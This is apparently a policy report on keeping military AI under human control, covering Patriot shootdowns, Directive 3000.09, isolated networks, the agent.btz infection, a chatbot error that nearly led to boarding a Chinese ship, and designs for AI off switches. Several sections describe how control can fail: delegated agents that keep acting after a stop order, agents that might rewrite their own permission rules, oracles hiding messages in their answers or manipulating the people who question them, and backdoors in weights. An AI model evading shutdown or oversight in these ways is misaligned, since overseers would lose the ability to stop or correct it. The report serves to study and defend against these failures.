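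Hawley doubts that people can supervise a reliable machine well for long periods, because they lose alertness and skill and then have to make a decision almost at once. Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who asked for the human-factors study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in practice, a fully automated system. He would still keep automatic mode, because a large missile attack would overwhelm a crew that had to approve each shot.

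More control would have helped in 2003 only if it had come with better information. Somebody had the power to prevent each shootdown, but almost everything those people knew about the target came from the system they would have had to overrule. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not see the wider air picture, and the tactical director in the other shootdown apparently was not thinking about the batteries' firing mode. The Army has since added oversight to the firing chain and taught trainees how to question a classification, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script.

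### The written rules

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous one whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur."

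One purpose of the directive is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. Under its glossary, officials must reduce the risk to an acceptable level without giving up the mission, so they do not have to seek "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets." This is the same always/never problem as with nuclear weapons, but without numerical limits, because the officials who approve each weapon decide what risk is acceptable.

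Several provisions deal with stopping a weapon. It must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it "will terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Before the military fields a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that programmers can change it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This gives the unit a possible alternative to switching the weapon off.

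The directive also repeats the five ethical principles for AI that the defence secretary adopted in February 2020. Under the "governable" principle, the department will build its AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior."

Other governments have accepted similar language. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. States that endorse it agree on the need for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of "governability" in nearly the same terms. British policy, published in 2022, focuses on the people involved and calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify,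 select and attack targets.

At UN talks in 2018, China proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons by several features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A weapon with a working off switch would seem to fall outside that definition, so a ban based on it would forbid very little. China's 2021 position paper on military AI was more demanding and asked states to ensure that people could halt such weapons at any time. These international texts are all statements of policy, and none gives outsiders a way to check whether a particular switch works.

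The American directive would have helped with one of the 2003 accidents. It requires an interface that shows operators which actions they must take and which the system will take by itself. With that information, a tactical director might have realised that "ready" meant "fire". The "governable" principle would have helped less. It provides for stopping a system that behaves in unintended ways, but the Patriots were working as designed with the data they had, and nothing looked unintended until an aircraft was lost. The directive also does not require a unit to have a substitute ready for a weapon it deactivates.

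Hawley's experience is a reason to be cautious about all such wording. For roughly 20 years before he wrote, air defence systems had operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. He says officials would declare that they met the requirement even when they had little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

### Which systems the rules cover

Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems and expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything else that is not a weapon system, however autonomous. It therefore does not cover an AI agent that attacks or defends a computer network.

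A model that drafts target lists is harder to classify. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators or prioritize them. A model built into a weapon's fire control for those purposes would probably fall under the directive. If an analyst at headquarters asks a chatbot for a target list and sends it to a squadron, the weapon is the aircraft and its bombs, and the model looks like office software. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says it is unclear where AI agents that would plan and carry out multi-step actions for commanders would fall. The question already matters in practice, since NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Claude and ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets in conflicts like the one in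 Iran.

The table applies the directive's published text to five uses. The answers for the Patriot and the two target-list cases are interpretations, because the directive does not name them.

| Use | Design rules in 3000.09 | Senior review in 3000.09 | "Governable" principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that selects and attacks targets by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patriot in automatic mode, guarding a base against missiles | Yes | Probably exempt | Yes, if it uses AI |
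| Model inside a weapon that ranks targets for an operator to choose | Probably | No | Yes |
| Model that drafts a target list at headquarters | Probably not | No | Yes |
| AI agent that runs a cyber operation | No | No | Yes |

The senior review in the third column requires three top officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks are exempt. The exemption makes sense because those attacks leave no time for a slower defence, but it seems to cover the kind of weapon that shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The design rules still apply after a waiver, but the three officials no longer check that the weapon meets them.

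The "governable" principle covers everything in the table because it refers to AI capabilities in general. The directive backs the principle with tests and named officials for weapons, but does nothing comparable for a planning model or a cyber agent, which may do more damage than a single drone and be harder to take out of service.

Some weapons also remain semi-autonomous only because people choose to use them that way. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission on its own. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the drone waits for an operator's decision before it attacks. Where such a limit is only a procedure, a commander can relax it under pressure, as the tactical director did with his launchers.

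### The overdue revision

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive. No revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read.

Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He also argued that the United States might lose its bases or its right to fly in an allied country after an accident there, which would give an adversary a motive to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. He asked how the update would prevent friendly fire that began with a target recommendation from AI decision-support software, which the current directive barely covers. He requested answers by 26 June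 but had not received any when NOTUS spoke to him that month.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and cited the directive in support. The directive's published text is less strict. It sets out how to get approval for weapons that choose their own targets, and it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that this phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the situation.

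Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried than Gallego. He trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, and he would like Congress to write the human role into law. The Patriot shootdowns weaken his argument, because the Army also wanted that system to be reliable and thought it was. The Senate's draft defence bill, as it stood in June, would have put some of the directive's testing rules into law and barred the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but it did not define that judgment either.

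### The case for faster fielding

Hegseth argues that slow approval also costs lives. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The same report, from Reuters, gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date in six months, and that lawmakers must consider what adversaries will field.

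A Pentagon memorandum on weapons against drones puts this view into practice. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, gives the memorandum's terms. Vincent (2026) reported a corrected version on 10 November in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Approving officials must treat delay as an operational risk. Anyone who refuses a request must record the reasons, but the release mentions no such duty for approvals. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

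The last of these rules is reasonable if officials recognise material changes when they occur. The Army entered the 2003 war with its confidence in automatic mode from 1991, but friendly sorties in 2003 outnumbered enemy missile engagements by more than 4,000 to one. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's largely automatic protocol a poor match for those conditions, but only after the shootdowns. According to the release, the memorandum does not authorise any compromise of safety.

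Speed can also make a system safer if it means that users find faults earlier. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the Air Force planned flights with software from its in-house software unit, Kessel Run. The program began to fail as the number of flights grew. *Machine Failing* describes how the programmers used reports from the people running the airlift to make several fixes within 12 hours, so the Air Force did not have to abandon the tool mid-operation. Flight-planning software is not a weapon, though, and a bad fix to a missile battery might go unnoticed until the battery fired.

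Hegseth also announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which does not exist yet. Under a four-star officer, it would build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan, dated 30 November, to send President Trump a commander's name by 7 January 2027 and to have an initial capability by 1 October. The planners noted that if Congress does not pass the legislation they want, the defence secretary can delegate authority he already has.

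The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that their preparatory office will try out a way of buying weapons that connects operators, developers and manufacturers. That might fix the fault *Machine Failing* found in Patriot, where soldiers' input came too late. The National Law Review article also describes a Senate proposal for a similar command with authority over operational testing. That command would be responsible for getting autonomous weapons into service quickly and would also help decide whether they were ready.

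## Isolated military networks and the AI models that run on them

The US military keeps its secrets on isolated networks, which have no direct connection to the public internet. The obvious way to confine an AI model is to run it on one of them. A model there cannot contact an outside server by itself, and its vendor cannot change it remotely. But people on the network still use the model, and they move data on and off the network every day. In 2008, malicious software reached the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks on removable drives. The military banned the drives, then made exceptions 15 months later for work that needed them.

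### How the networks are separated

The Department of Defense's *DISN Connection Process Guide* lists a separate data service for each level of secrecy. NIPRNet carries sensitive but unclassified data, SIPRNet carries secret data, and JWICS carries top-secret intelligence. Each is a security domain, which Adam's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2024) defines as a system with one security level, one policy and one authority in charge. A domain can be as small as the wiring that links a vehicle's electronics.

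Complete separation would make these networks nearly useless, because commanders need to combine data from several of them and share some with allies. The Pentagon therefore installs controlled gates, which it calls cross domain solutions. A firewall usually joins networks at the same security level, whereas a cross domain solution, in Adam's words, "opens doors that are normally closed". An access gate lets someone at a secret terminal operate a computer on a less secret network. The terminal sends keystrokes and receives a picture of the screen, but no files move. A transfer gate moves the data itself and filters it for malicious code and for secrets that should not leave. Bachicha, who leads work on transfer gates at Sandia National Laboratories, includes one-way links and hand-carried media among the transfer methods.

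The rules for opening those doors involve the same trade-off as the rules for weapons. Under the Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), officials may approve a flow of information "to meet essential mission requirements", and must balance the operational need against the risk to every system affected. If staff find a connection running without approval, they must tell the chain of command immediately, but the commanders decide whether to disconnect it. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the technical requirements and oversees the testing, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. Adam warns that a new design can take two to five years and cost millions of dollars, so programmes usually buy or modify an existing one.

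Strictly speaking, an air-gapped network has no data link to any less secure network. People often call SIPRNet and JWICS "air-gapped" because they are separate from the internet, but a network with a transfer gate is isolated rather than air-gapped.

### What isolation leaves open

The table sets out what isolation does to the main paths between an AI model and the rest of the world.

| Path | Effect of isolation |
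|---|---|
| The model contacts a server on the internet | Blocked, unless a gate lets the traffic through |
| The vendor stops, changes or repairs the model remotely | Blocked |
| Someone sends a file through a transfer gate | Open, but filtered |
| Someone carries a drive between networks | Open, unless rules and equipment prevent it |
| An AI agent changes records on the same network | Open |
| An authorised user reads an answer and acts on it | Open |

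Shutting out the vendor protects the military from deliberate interference by the vendor, but it also delays the vendor's repairs when there is a fault. The remaining routes into the network are open mainly to authorized people. Adam's list of dangers to the gates includes malicious insiders, supplies that have been tampered with and the accidental release of secrets.

A filter does little about the last path in the table, because it checks for malicious code and misplaced secrets, not for wrong assessments of an enemy's plans. Such assessments are examples of the bad performance that Lampson set aside.

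### The agent.btz infection

In June 2008 malicious software turned up on the military computers of a NATO government, and a Finnish security company named it agent.btz. It copied itself from removable drives to computers and back. By October it had reached SIPRNet and JWICS. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, reconstructed the episode for the Washington Post from interviews with two dozen officials and others who knew the operation.

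A young NSA analyst noticed the infection because the software was sending out signals to try to get instructions from a master computer. Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn later told an audience, "We did not think our classified networks could be penetrated," according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs LIVE*.

Investigators collected thousands of drives but never found the first infected one. Lynn (2010) wrote in *Defending a New Domain* that a drive had infected a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Officials who spoke to Nakashima thought it likely that somebody in Afghanistan had used a drive at an internet café and then in a classified machine. In either case, an authorised user probably carried the malware in.

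The NSA's director heard about the breach at 4.30 p.m. on Friday 24 October. Overnight his analysts realised that, since the software was requesting instructions, they could reply with an instruction to shut down. They first had to make sure that the reply would not disturb the programs that battlefield commanders used for intelligence and communications. On Saturday afternoon they took a server to a nearby defence office and ran a test, which shut the software down about 22 hours after the director had heard of the breach.

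*Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that removing the malware from every network took nearly 14 months. Technicians had to isolate individual computers, take them offline, clean them and reformat the drives. Gen. Kevin Chilton, the head of US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer after more than a month. A military that wanted to withdraw an AI model from every machine would need an inventory of its computers before the emergency began.

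Although the software got into the classified networks, their isolation did limit the damage and seems to have kept the data from leaving. Officials told Nakashima that they had no evidence the software ever reached its master computer or delivered secret documents to an enemy. Shachtman pointed out that the networks had very limited connections to the internet, so an intruder would have struggled to use the infection even if he knew about it. The software's attempts to communicate also revealed its presence, but an AI model that misleads its users through an approved channel need not send any such signal.

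People disagreed about whether the infection was an attack. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service, but some people who had worked on the clean-up told Shachtman that they could not confirm it. A security company had rated the parent program's risk as "very low", and Shachtman wondered why a spy service would use something so feeble. Lynn replied that its weakness proved his point, because even a poor tool had compromised the networks. In 2016 a joint report by the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security linked agent.btz to Russian intelligence. Lynn's reply matters more here than who wrote the program, because the military had trouble containing software that could not adapt to the people hunting it.

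### Why the ban on drives did not last

Strategic Command banned removable drives across the department in November 2008. Officers in the field objected, because many used the drives to download combat imagery or share after-action reports. Troops with slow network connections had few other ways to move large files.

The rate of new infections fell in early 2009, but the ban continued until 12 February 2010. According to the official account, Garamone's *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans* (2010), Strategic Command had tested protective measures and would now allow government-owned drives for essential missions, with approval, scanning and random audits. FCW's *DOD details strict flash drive rules* (2010) adds that troops could use a drive only as a last resort, when no authorised network could do the job.

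Units on active operations had priority, and the command sent its first kits of scanning equipment mainly to Afghanistan. The military thus relaxed its rule on the drives first in the place that had had the most infections, because the work there needed the drives most. The new equipment may have made this safe enough.

Officials said that better protection had made the ban on USB drives unnecessary. But in a Wired article that ComSec LLC reprinted as *Hackers, Troops Rejoice* (2010), a cyber defence specialist at Strategic Command said that "not much changed" and that the command lacked the support to enforce a ban indefinitely. Route Fifty's *DOD lifts ban on USB drives* (2010) also called the ban unpopular and potentially unenforceable. The scanning kits were real, so the official explanation has some merit, but a command confident of enforcing the ban could have waited longer to lift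 it.

Other parts of the military were in less of a hurry. Army News Service (2010) reported that the Army would keep its ban while it studied the problem, and *Thumb drives/flash media still prohibited on Air Force network* (Hoggatt, 2010) reported that the Air Force was keeping its ban too. Vice Adm. Carl Mauney, Strategic Command's deputy commander, expected that some organisations would not want the drives back because their people had learned to work without them. A restriction can evidently survive if people have time to build a substitute, but a unit in the middle of an operation may not have that time.

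Even the new defences did not control what authorised users took out. Nakashima notes that they did not stop a huge collection of documents from being transferred from a classified network to WikiLeaks. Lynn had already concluded that a "fortress mentality" would not work, and that defenders must also hunt for intruders inside their own networks. For an AI model, that means monitoring what it and its users do on the network, however strong the boundary is.

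### How frontier models reached isolated networks

In May 2024 thousands of US intelligence analysts were using Osiris, a CIA tool built on several companies' models. According to Fortune (2024), it ran on unclassified and publicly or commercially available data. The CIA's technology chief, Nand Mulchandani, advised treating such models like a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up.

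That same month, Microsoft announced that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies. The model could read users' files without learning from them. Anthropic's Claude later became available on classified networks through the software contractor Palantir.

By January 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use AI models much more widely. A memorandum announcing its AI strategy, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, promised America's leading models to three million personnel "at all classification levels". Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists more supplier agreements that year, including a reported deal for Grok in February and a partnership with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 also includes orders to share models across networks.

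On an isolated network, the vendor typically supplies the weights, and the government or a cloud contractor runs them on computers inside the boundary. Contractors may also run part of the boundary itself, since cloud companies operate some of the government's cross-domain services, according to Adam. Anthropic says it has no access to Claude once the model is deployed on such a network.

The same people control updates, since somebody has to bring the new weights across, test them and replace the old copy. This gives the military a stable model that no vendor can change overnight, but a known fault remains until the replacement arrives. Lynn wrote in 2010 that the Pentagon took an average of 81 months to bring a new computer system into operation after first funding it. A frontier model would have been superseded several times by then, so commanders have good reason to want faster transfers,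 which leave less time for inspection.

Inspection is also harder for a model than for ordinary software. A technician can check that a file of weights is exactly the one the vendor sent, but cannot tell from the weights how the model will behave in every situation. An approved file can therefore contain a fault, deliberate or not, and isolating the network will not remove it. Lynn warned that outsiders could hide "kill switches" and backdoors in the military's chips, and he called tampering almost impossible to detect.

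### An AI that only gives advice

An operator could go further than isolation and forbid the model to use any tools, so that it could only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called such a system an Oracle AI in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

The main difficulty is that operators build an oracle to use its answers. An oracle whose answers nobody acted on would be harmless but worthless. When people do act on them, the system affects the world through those people, even if it has no tools. The problem gets worse as the system becomes more capable, because operators will ask it questions they could not answer themselves and will find its answers harder to judge. A system with aims of its own could exploit this by manipulating the people who question it.

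Bostrom returned to the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he saw advantages in an oracle, including that its operators could limit what it could express. An oracle that takes only yes-or-no questions could reply with a single bit, the smallest unit of information. A choice from 16 prepared answers carries at most four bits, while a 500-word report carries thousands. Narrow questions therefore leave much less room for hidden messages or persuasion, just as Lampson's cap on a channel limits how fast a program can leak.

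Bostrom also suggested asking several oracles with different designs and information, and comparing their answers. Even an untrustworthy oracle could be useful for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding a mathematical proof. Some military problems are like this. For example, a planner can check that a proposed supply route avoids closed roads and needs no more fuel than is available, without knowing how the model found it.

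Answers to intelligence questions are often much harder to check. If a model's answer is that a ship is carrying weapons parts, the surest check is to board the ship, which is the action the answer is supposed to justify. Even a one-bit answer, yes or no, could start a fight. Narrow questions make manipulation harder, but they do little to protect against a mistaken answer that somebody believes.

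### The report on the Chinese ship

A case of this kind became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese vessel in the Middle East. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) gives the basis of the story as four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, so the details below depend on those sources. (The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* attributes the account to the Department of War, but the other outlets trace it to CNN.)

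In the spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

The analyst then used AI again, this time to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The formatting added no evidence, but it removed the most visible sign that the claim had come from a chatbot. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship, aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.

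Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and learned how the analyst had produced it. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the outcome more mildly, as a misuse of resources, because officials caught the mistake in time.

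CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product, so the network it ran on is unknown. The network would have made little difference, because the analyst sent the chatbot's conclusion up the chain of command by the normal route. The chatbot did not need to escape its network or have any aim of its own. Armstrong and his colleagues were concerned with systems far more capable than people, but here an ordinary error spread in the same way, because a person trusted the system.

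The officials eventually caught the error by checking where the claim had come from and finding that the evidence did not support it. They did not need to know what was in the hold. A rule that every report must identify any AI-generated conclusion and link it to its sources would let the first reader make the same check. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI targeting mistakes.

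Checking a chatbot's answer with a second tool helps very little if both run the same model under different names, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a chatbot misreads one manifest in 50. If a second model makes mistakes equally often but independently, both will be wrong about the same manifest only once in 2,500 cases. Two copies of one model will tend to fail on the same manifests. A former senior official told CNN that internal government tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so an analyst who consults two of them may be consulting the same model twice.

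### The case for small local models

Some critics of the Pentagon's approach favor smaller models trained for particular military tasks and run on a unit's own computers. Tyler Saltsman, head of the military AI company EdgeRunner AI, argued for them in an interview carried by The Western Journal. He thinks general-purpose models understand too little of military doctrine, terminology and conditions. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also prefers "air-gapped, task-specific systems with limited autonomy" to general-purpose models connected to the internet.

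A small model has advantages for confinement. A unit can test it on the questions it will face, and an attacker has no internet connection to exploit. Its operators can shut it down by switching off their own machine, without interrupting anyone else's work or calling the vendor. Losing one narrow tool should damage an operation less than losing a general model that supports planning, intelligence and logistics at once.

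Saltsman sells such models, so his comparison should be treated with some caution. His company also won a Space Force contract to develop AI agents, which shows that a small local model need not be limited to giving advice. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organisation, made a narrower criticism of the ship case, saying that the analyst had used a chatbot for something it was not designed to do. He wanted people to learn which tools suit which jobs.

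A specialised tool can still mislead people who rely on it too heavily. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing 157 people, including about 123 children, according to UN investigators. The Western Journal cites a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators blamed outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and overreliance on the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for targeting. Saltsman took the strike as evidence that AI models need newer military data. But a model without a network connection gets new data only when somebody brings it, so his remedy could make the problem of outdated data worse.

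Lynch would not blame AI alone for Minab. He recalled that the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in the 1990s because of bad map data. He also cited an analysis of civilian deaths from US action in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the deaths it examined to misidentified targets. If an AI system eventually identified targets better than people do, refusing its advice would also cause deaths. This is a reason to measure the error rate of any tool, whatever its size, before a unit depends on it.

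Small models may also get less scrutiny. A local system can be built on an open model, whose weights anyone can download and adapt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a new government review of AI models exempts open ones, including many from Chinese companies. An executive whose company had been briefed on the policy said the exemption made no sense because open models could be just as dangerous.

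Local copies are also harder to withdraw. A soldier can immediately switch off a model running on a laptop, but a general who wants to remove it from every unit must first find every laptop that has a copy. In 2008, Strategic Command could not count its computers even though they were connected to a network.

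## Designs for an AI off switch

Operators can stop an AI system at several levels, from withdrawing one agent's access to a database to destroying the computers the system runs on. A switch with a longer reach shuts down more of the system but also stops more useful work. The table lists five designs in order of reach. The speeds for the first three are rough and assume that staff already know what to stop.

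| Design | Who can use it | Time to take effect | What it can leave running | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw an agent's permissions | Whoever manages accounts on the systems it uses | Seconds, or hours if those systems rarely recheck | The model, and other agents it has authorised | Steal an administrator's account and lock out healthy agents |
| Stop the running model | The operator, or the vendor if it hosts the model | Seconds | Other copies, and programs the agent started | Fake an alarm so that staff stop the model themselves |
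| Cut the network or power | Whoever runs the data centre | Seconds to minutes | Copies at other sites | Attack the cables or the power supply |
| Withhold a chip's licence | Whoever holds the signing keys | Up to the length of the licence, perhaps days | Chips without the lock | Steal or destroy the keys, or block renewals |
| Destroy the hardware | Staff on site, or a circuit that detects tampering | Almost at once for a circuit | Copies at other sites | Set off the circuit |

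### Withdrawing permissions

An operator can cut off an AI agent's access to other systems by revoking its accounts, passwords and other credentials, while the model continues to answer questions. Doing this on a mistaken suspicion does little damage, because staff can restore the access once they have checked.

Ma and Forzani (2026) point out in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that permissions are a weaker barrier against a very capable agent. The agent needs broad permissions to be useful, and it runs in the same software environment as the rules that restrict it, so it might find a way to change those rules.

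Agents can also start other agents and pass on part of their authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents can continue "running invisibly and ungoverned" after somebody terminates the agent supervising them. It recommends that a stop signal pass down to every agent, that each agent hand on less authority than it has, and that systems check an agent's authority at every sensitive action, not just at the start.

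A stop signal can get lost, so some designs make an agent's authority expire automatically. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes one such scheme, which it credits to earlier work, in which an agent's credentials stay valid only while it keeps receiving proof that its parent is running. This limits how long an agent can act after its parent stops, provided the timing and the keys are sound.

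Expiry is less helpful when several agents have authorised the same agent. According to *VERA* (2026), an operator may want to withdraw only the authority granted by one faulty agent, but the standard ways of cancelling a credential cancel all of it. *VERA* proposes signed records of each delegation, so that an operator can cancel one delegation and leave the others in force.

### A logistics agent that keeps going

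Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article from October 2026, describes a hypothetical military logistics system. An operator finds that some of the system's data is unreliable and suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments. The main program confirms the order and stops. But another agent, to which it had delegated part of the work, keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely.

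When an agent's permission expires affects how much the agent can do after the main program is stopped. In a hypothetical case, the main program gives a routing agent an eight-hour permission at 06:00, and the agent changes one shipment every five minutes. The operator stops the main program at 10:00. If nobody finds the routing agent, it can make 48 more changes before its permission expires at 14:00. If the permission instead expires ten minutes after the last proof that the main program is running, the agent can make about two.

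If every change needs fresh approval, an AI agent that routes shipments can make no changes without it. But each shipment then depends on a working link to the approval service, and an enemy who jams that link blocks good changes as well as bad ones. If the same agent also works for medical supply planners, cancelling all its access stops their deliveries too.

The operator also has a deadline. Suppose a convoy will pass its last turning point 40 minutes after a bad order. Staff take 25 minutes to notice the fault, ten to decide what to do and one to stop the main program. That leaves four minutes to discover that the routing agent is still running and stop it too. Noticing and deciding took 35 of the first 36 minutes. An article in Eurasia Review therefore argues that programmes should measure the whole response, including confirmation that it worked, and warns that a good average can hide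 the occasional delay that misses a deadline.

The article proposes that a defence programme should have to pass a test under realistic stress. The military must be able to revoke the system's authority everywhere, including in delegated agents and queued jobs. Independent records must confirm that the activity has stopped. Operators must be able to continue essential work without the AI.

The logistics system fails the first requirement because the routing agent kept its pass. Independent records would have revealed this, since the shipping system's own log would show changes after 10:00 whatever the main program displayed. This works only if the AI cannot alter the log. The last requirement is about the operator's willingness to act. An officer who can route shipments by hand, even slowly, has far less reason to delay the order to stop. A weapon could fail this requirement and still comply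 with the Pentagon's directive, which does not require a substitute.

The paper also argues that when evidence is missing, commanders should treat control as unverified, reduce the AI's permissions in proportion, and switch to a safer mode that they have already tested. This is sensible in peacetime, when a missing log usually means a fault that can be investigated. In wartime, it gives the enemy a reason to attack the logs, because destroying them would make the military restrict its own system. The rule is still better than continuing without the evidence, but only if the safer mode is good enough to fight with.

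### Stopping the model, the network or the power

Ending the running program is often enough. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept this as a practical safeguard for a model on known infrastructure. They think it fails when people cannot detect the danger in time, when they cannot trace it to machines within their reach, or when stopping the model would create a greater hazard. If a headquarters' planners have forgotten how to work without the model, stopping it may create such a hazard even if the switch works.

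Spare copies of an AI system keep an essential service running while staff shut one copy down, but they also give a faulty process more places to continue. A useful fallback must not share the fault, so it cannot be a second copy of the same model.

Cutting the network stops the model from sending commands but leaves it running. On an isolated military network, the model's tools are inside the boundary, so staff would have to cut internal links that may carry other traffic. Shutting down parts of the public internet would be far more drastic and a decision for governments. Cutting the power needs no cooperation from the software, but it shuts down everything else on the same machines. Both methods can be quick when the operator knows where the system is. According to Eurasia Review, the UK AI Security Institute ended a set of test runs in July 2026 and isolated the machines within an hour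 of detecting unusual data transfers.

If the model runs in a commercial cloud, the provider can suspend the customer's account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this method as usable now, and providers already use it routinely. Suspension has no effect on computers the customer owns, and a customer can sometimes move to another provider.

An operator might prefer to slow a suspect system instead of stopping it. Ma and Forzani propose circuits that restrict how fast a chip can use its own memory. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, cutting one of the chip's memory resources to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. The chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles, which is less than a tenth of a millisecond at a billion cycles a second. Reducing the main shared cache mostly slows the stage in which a model processes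 a request, while delaying access to that cache mostly slows the stage in which it generates an answer.

Slowing the model gives staff time to investigate while the system continues to do some work, which suits a commander who suspects a problem but has no proof. The model could not undo the slowdown, because the software has no access to the controls. But slowing a model does little against an agent that can cause great harm with a few short commands. Redirecting a convoy, for example, takes hardly any computation. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would detect the problem, and an enemy who triggered the slowdown might escape notice for some time if staff mistook it for ordinary congestion.

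### Chips that stop without a renewed licence

All these methods require somebody to know where the system is and to reach it. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Petrie chose this "deadman's switch" because nobody can reliably send an off signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place.

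The chip contains thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a simple function the chip needs, such as routing data. A block generates a long random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to the authority that licenses the chip. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance, and when it reaches zero the block stops its part of the chip. Each licence is tied to a new random number, so nobody can use it twice.

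A thief would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of a chip with 80 billion. The chip stores only the public key used to check signatures, so it holds no secret that an attacker could extract.

The design would work on an air-gapped network, since a courier could carry the numbers out and the licences back on a storage device. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that people have time to restore a broken connection. With a three-day licence, a dangerous model could run for up to three days after the authority refused to renew the licence, and a unit that lost contact just after a renewal could keep working for three days. A shorter licence would reduce both periods equally, stopping a dangerous model sooner but leaving the unit less time to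 restore contact.

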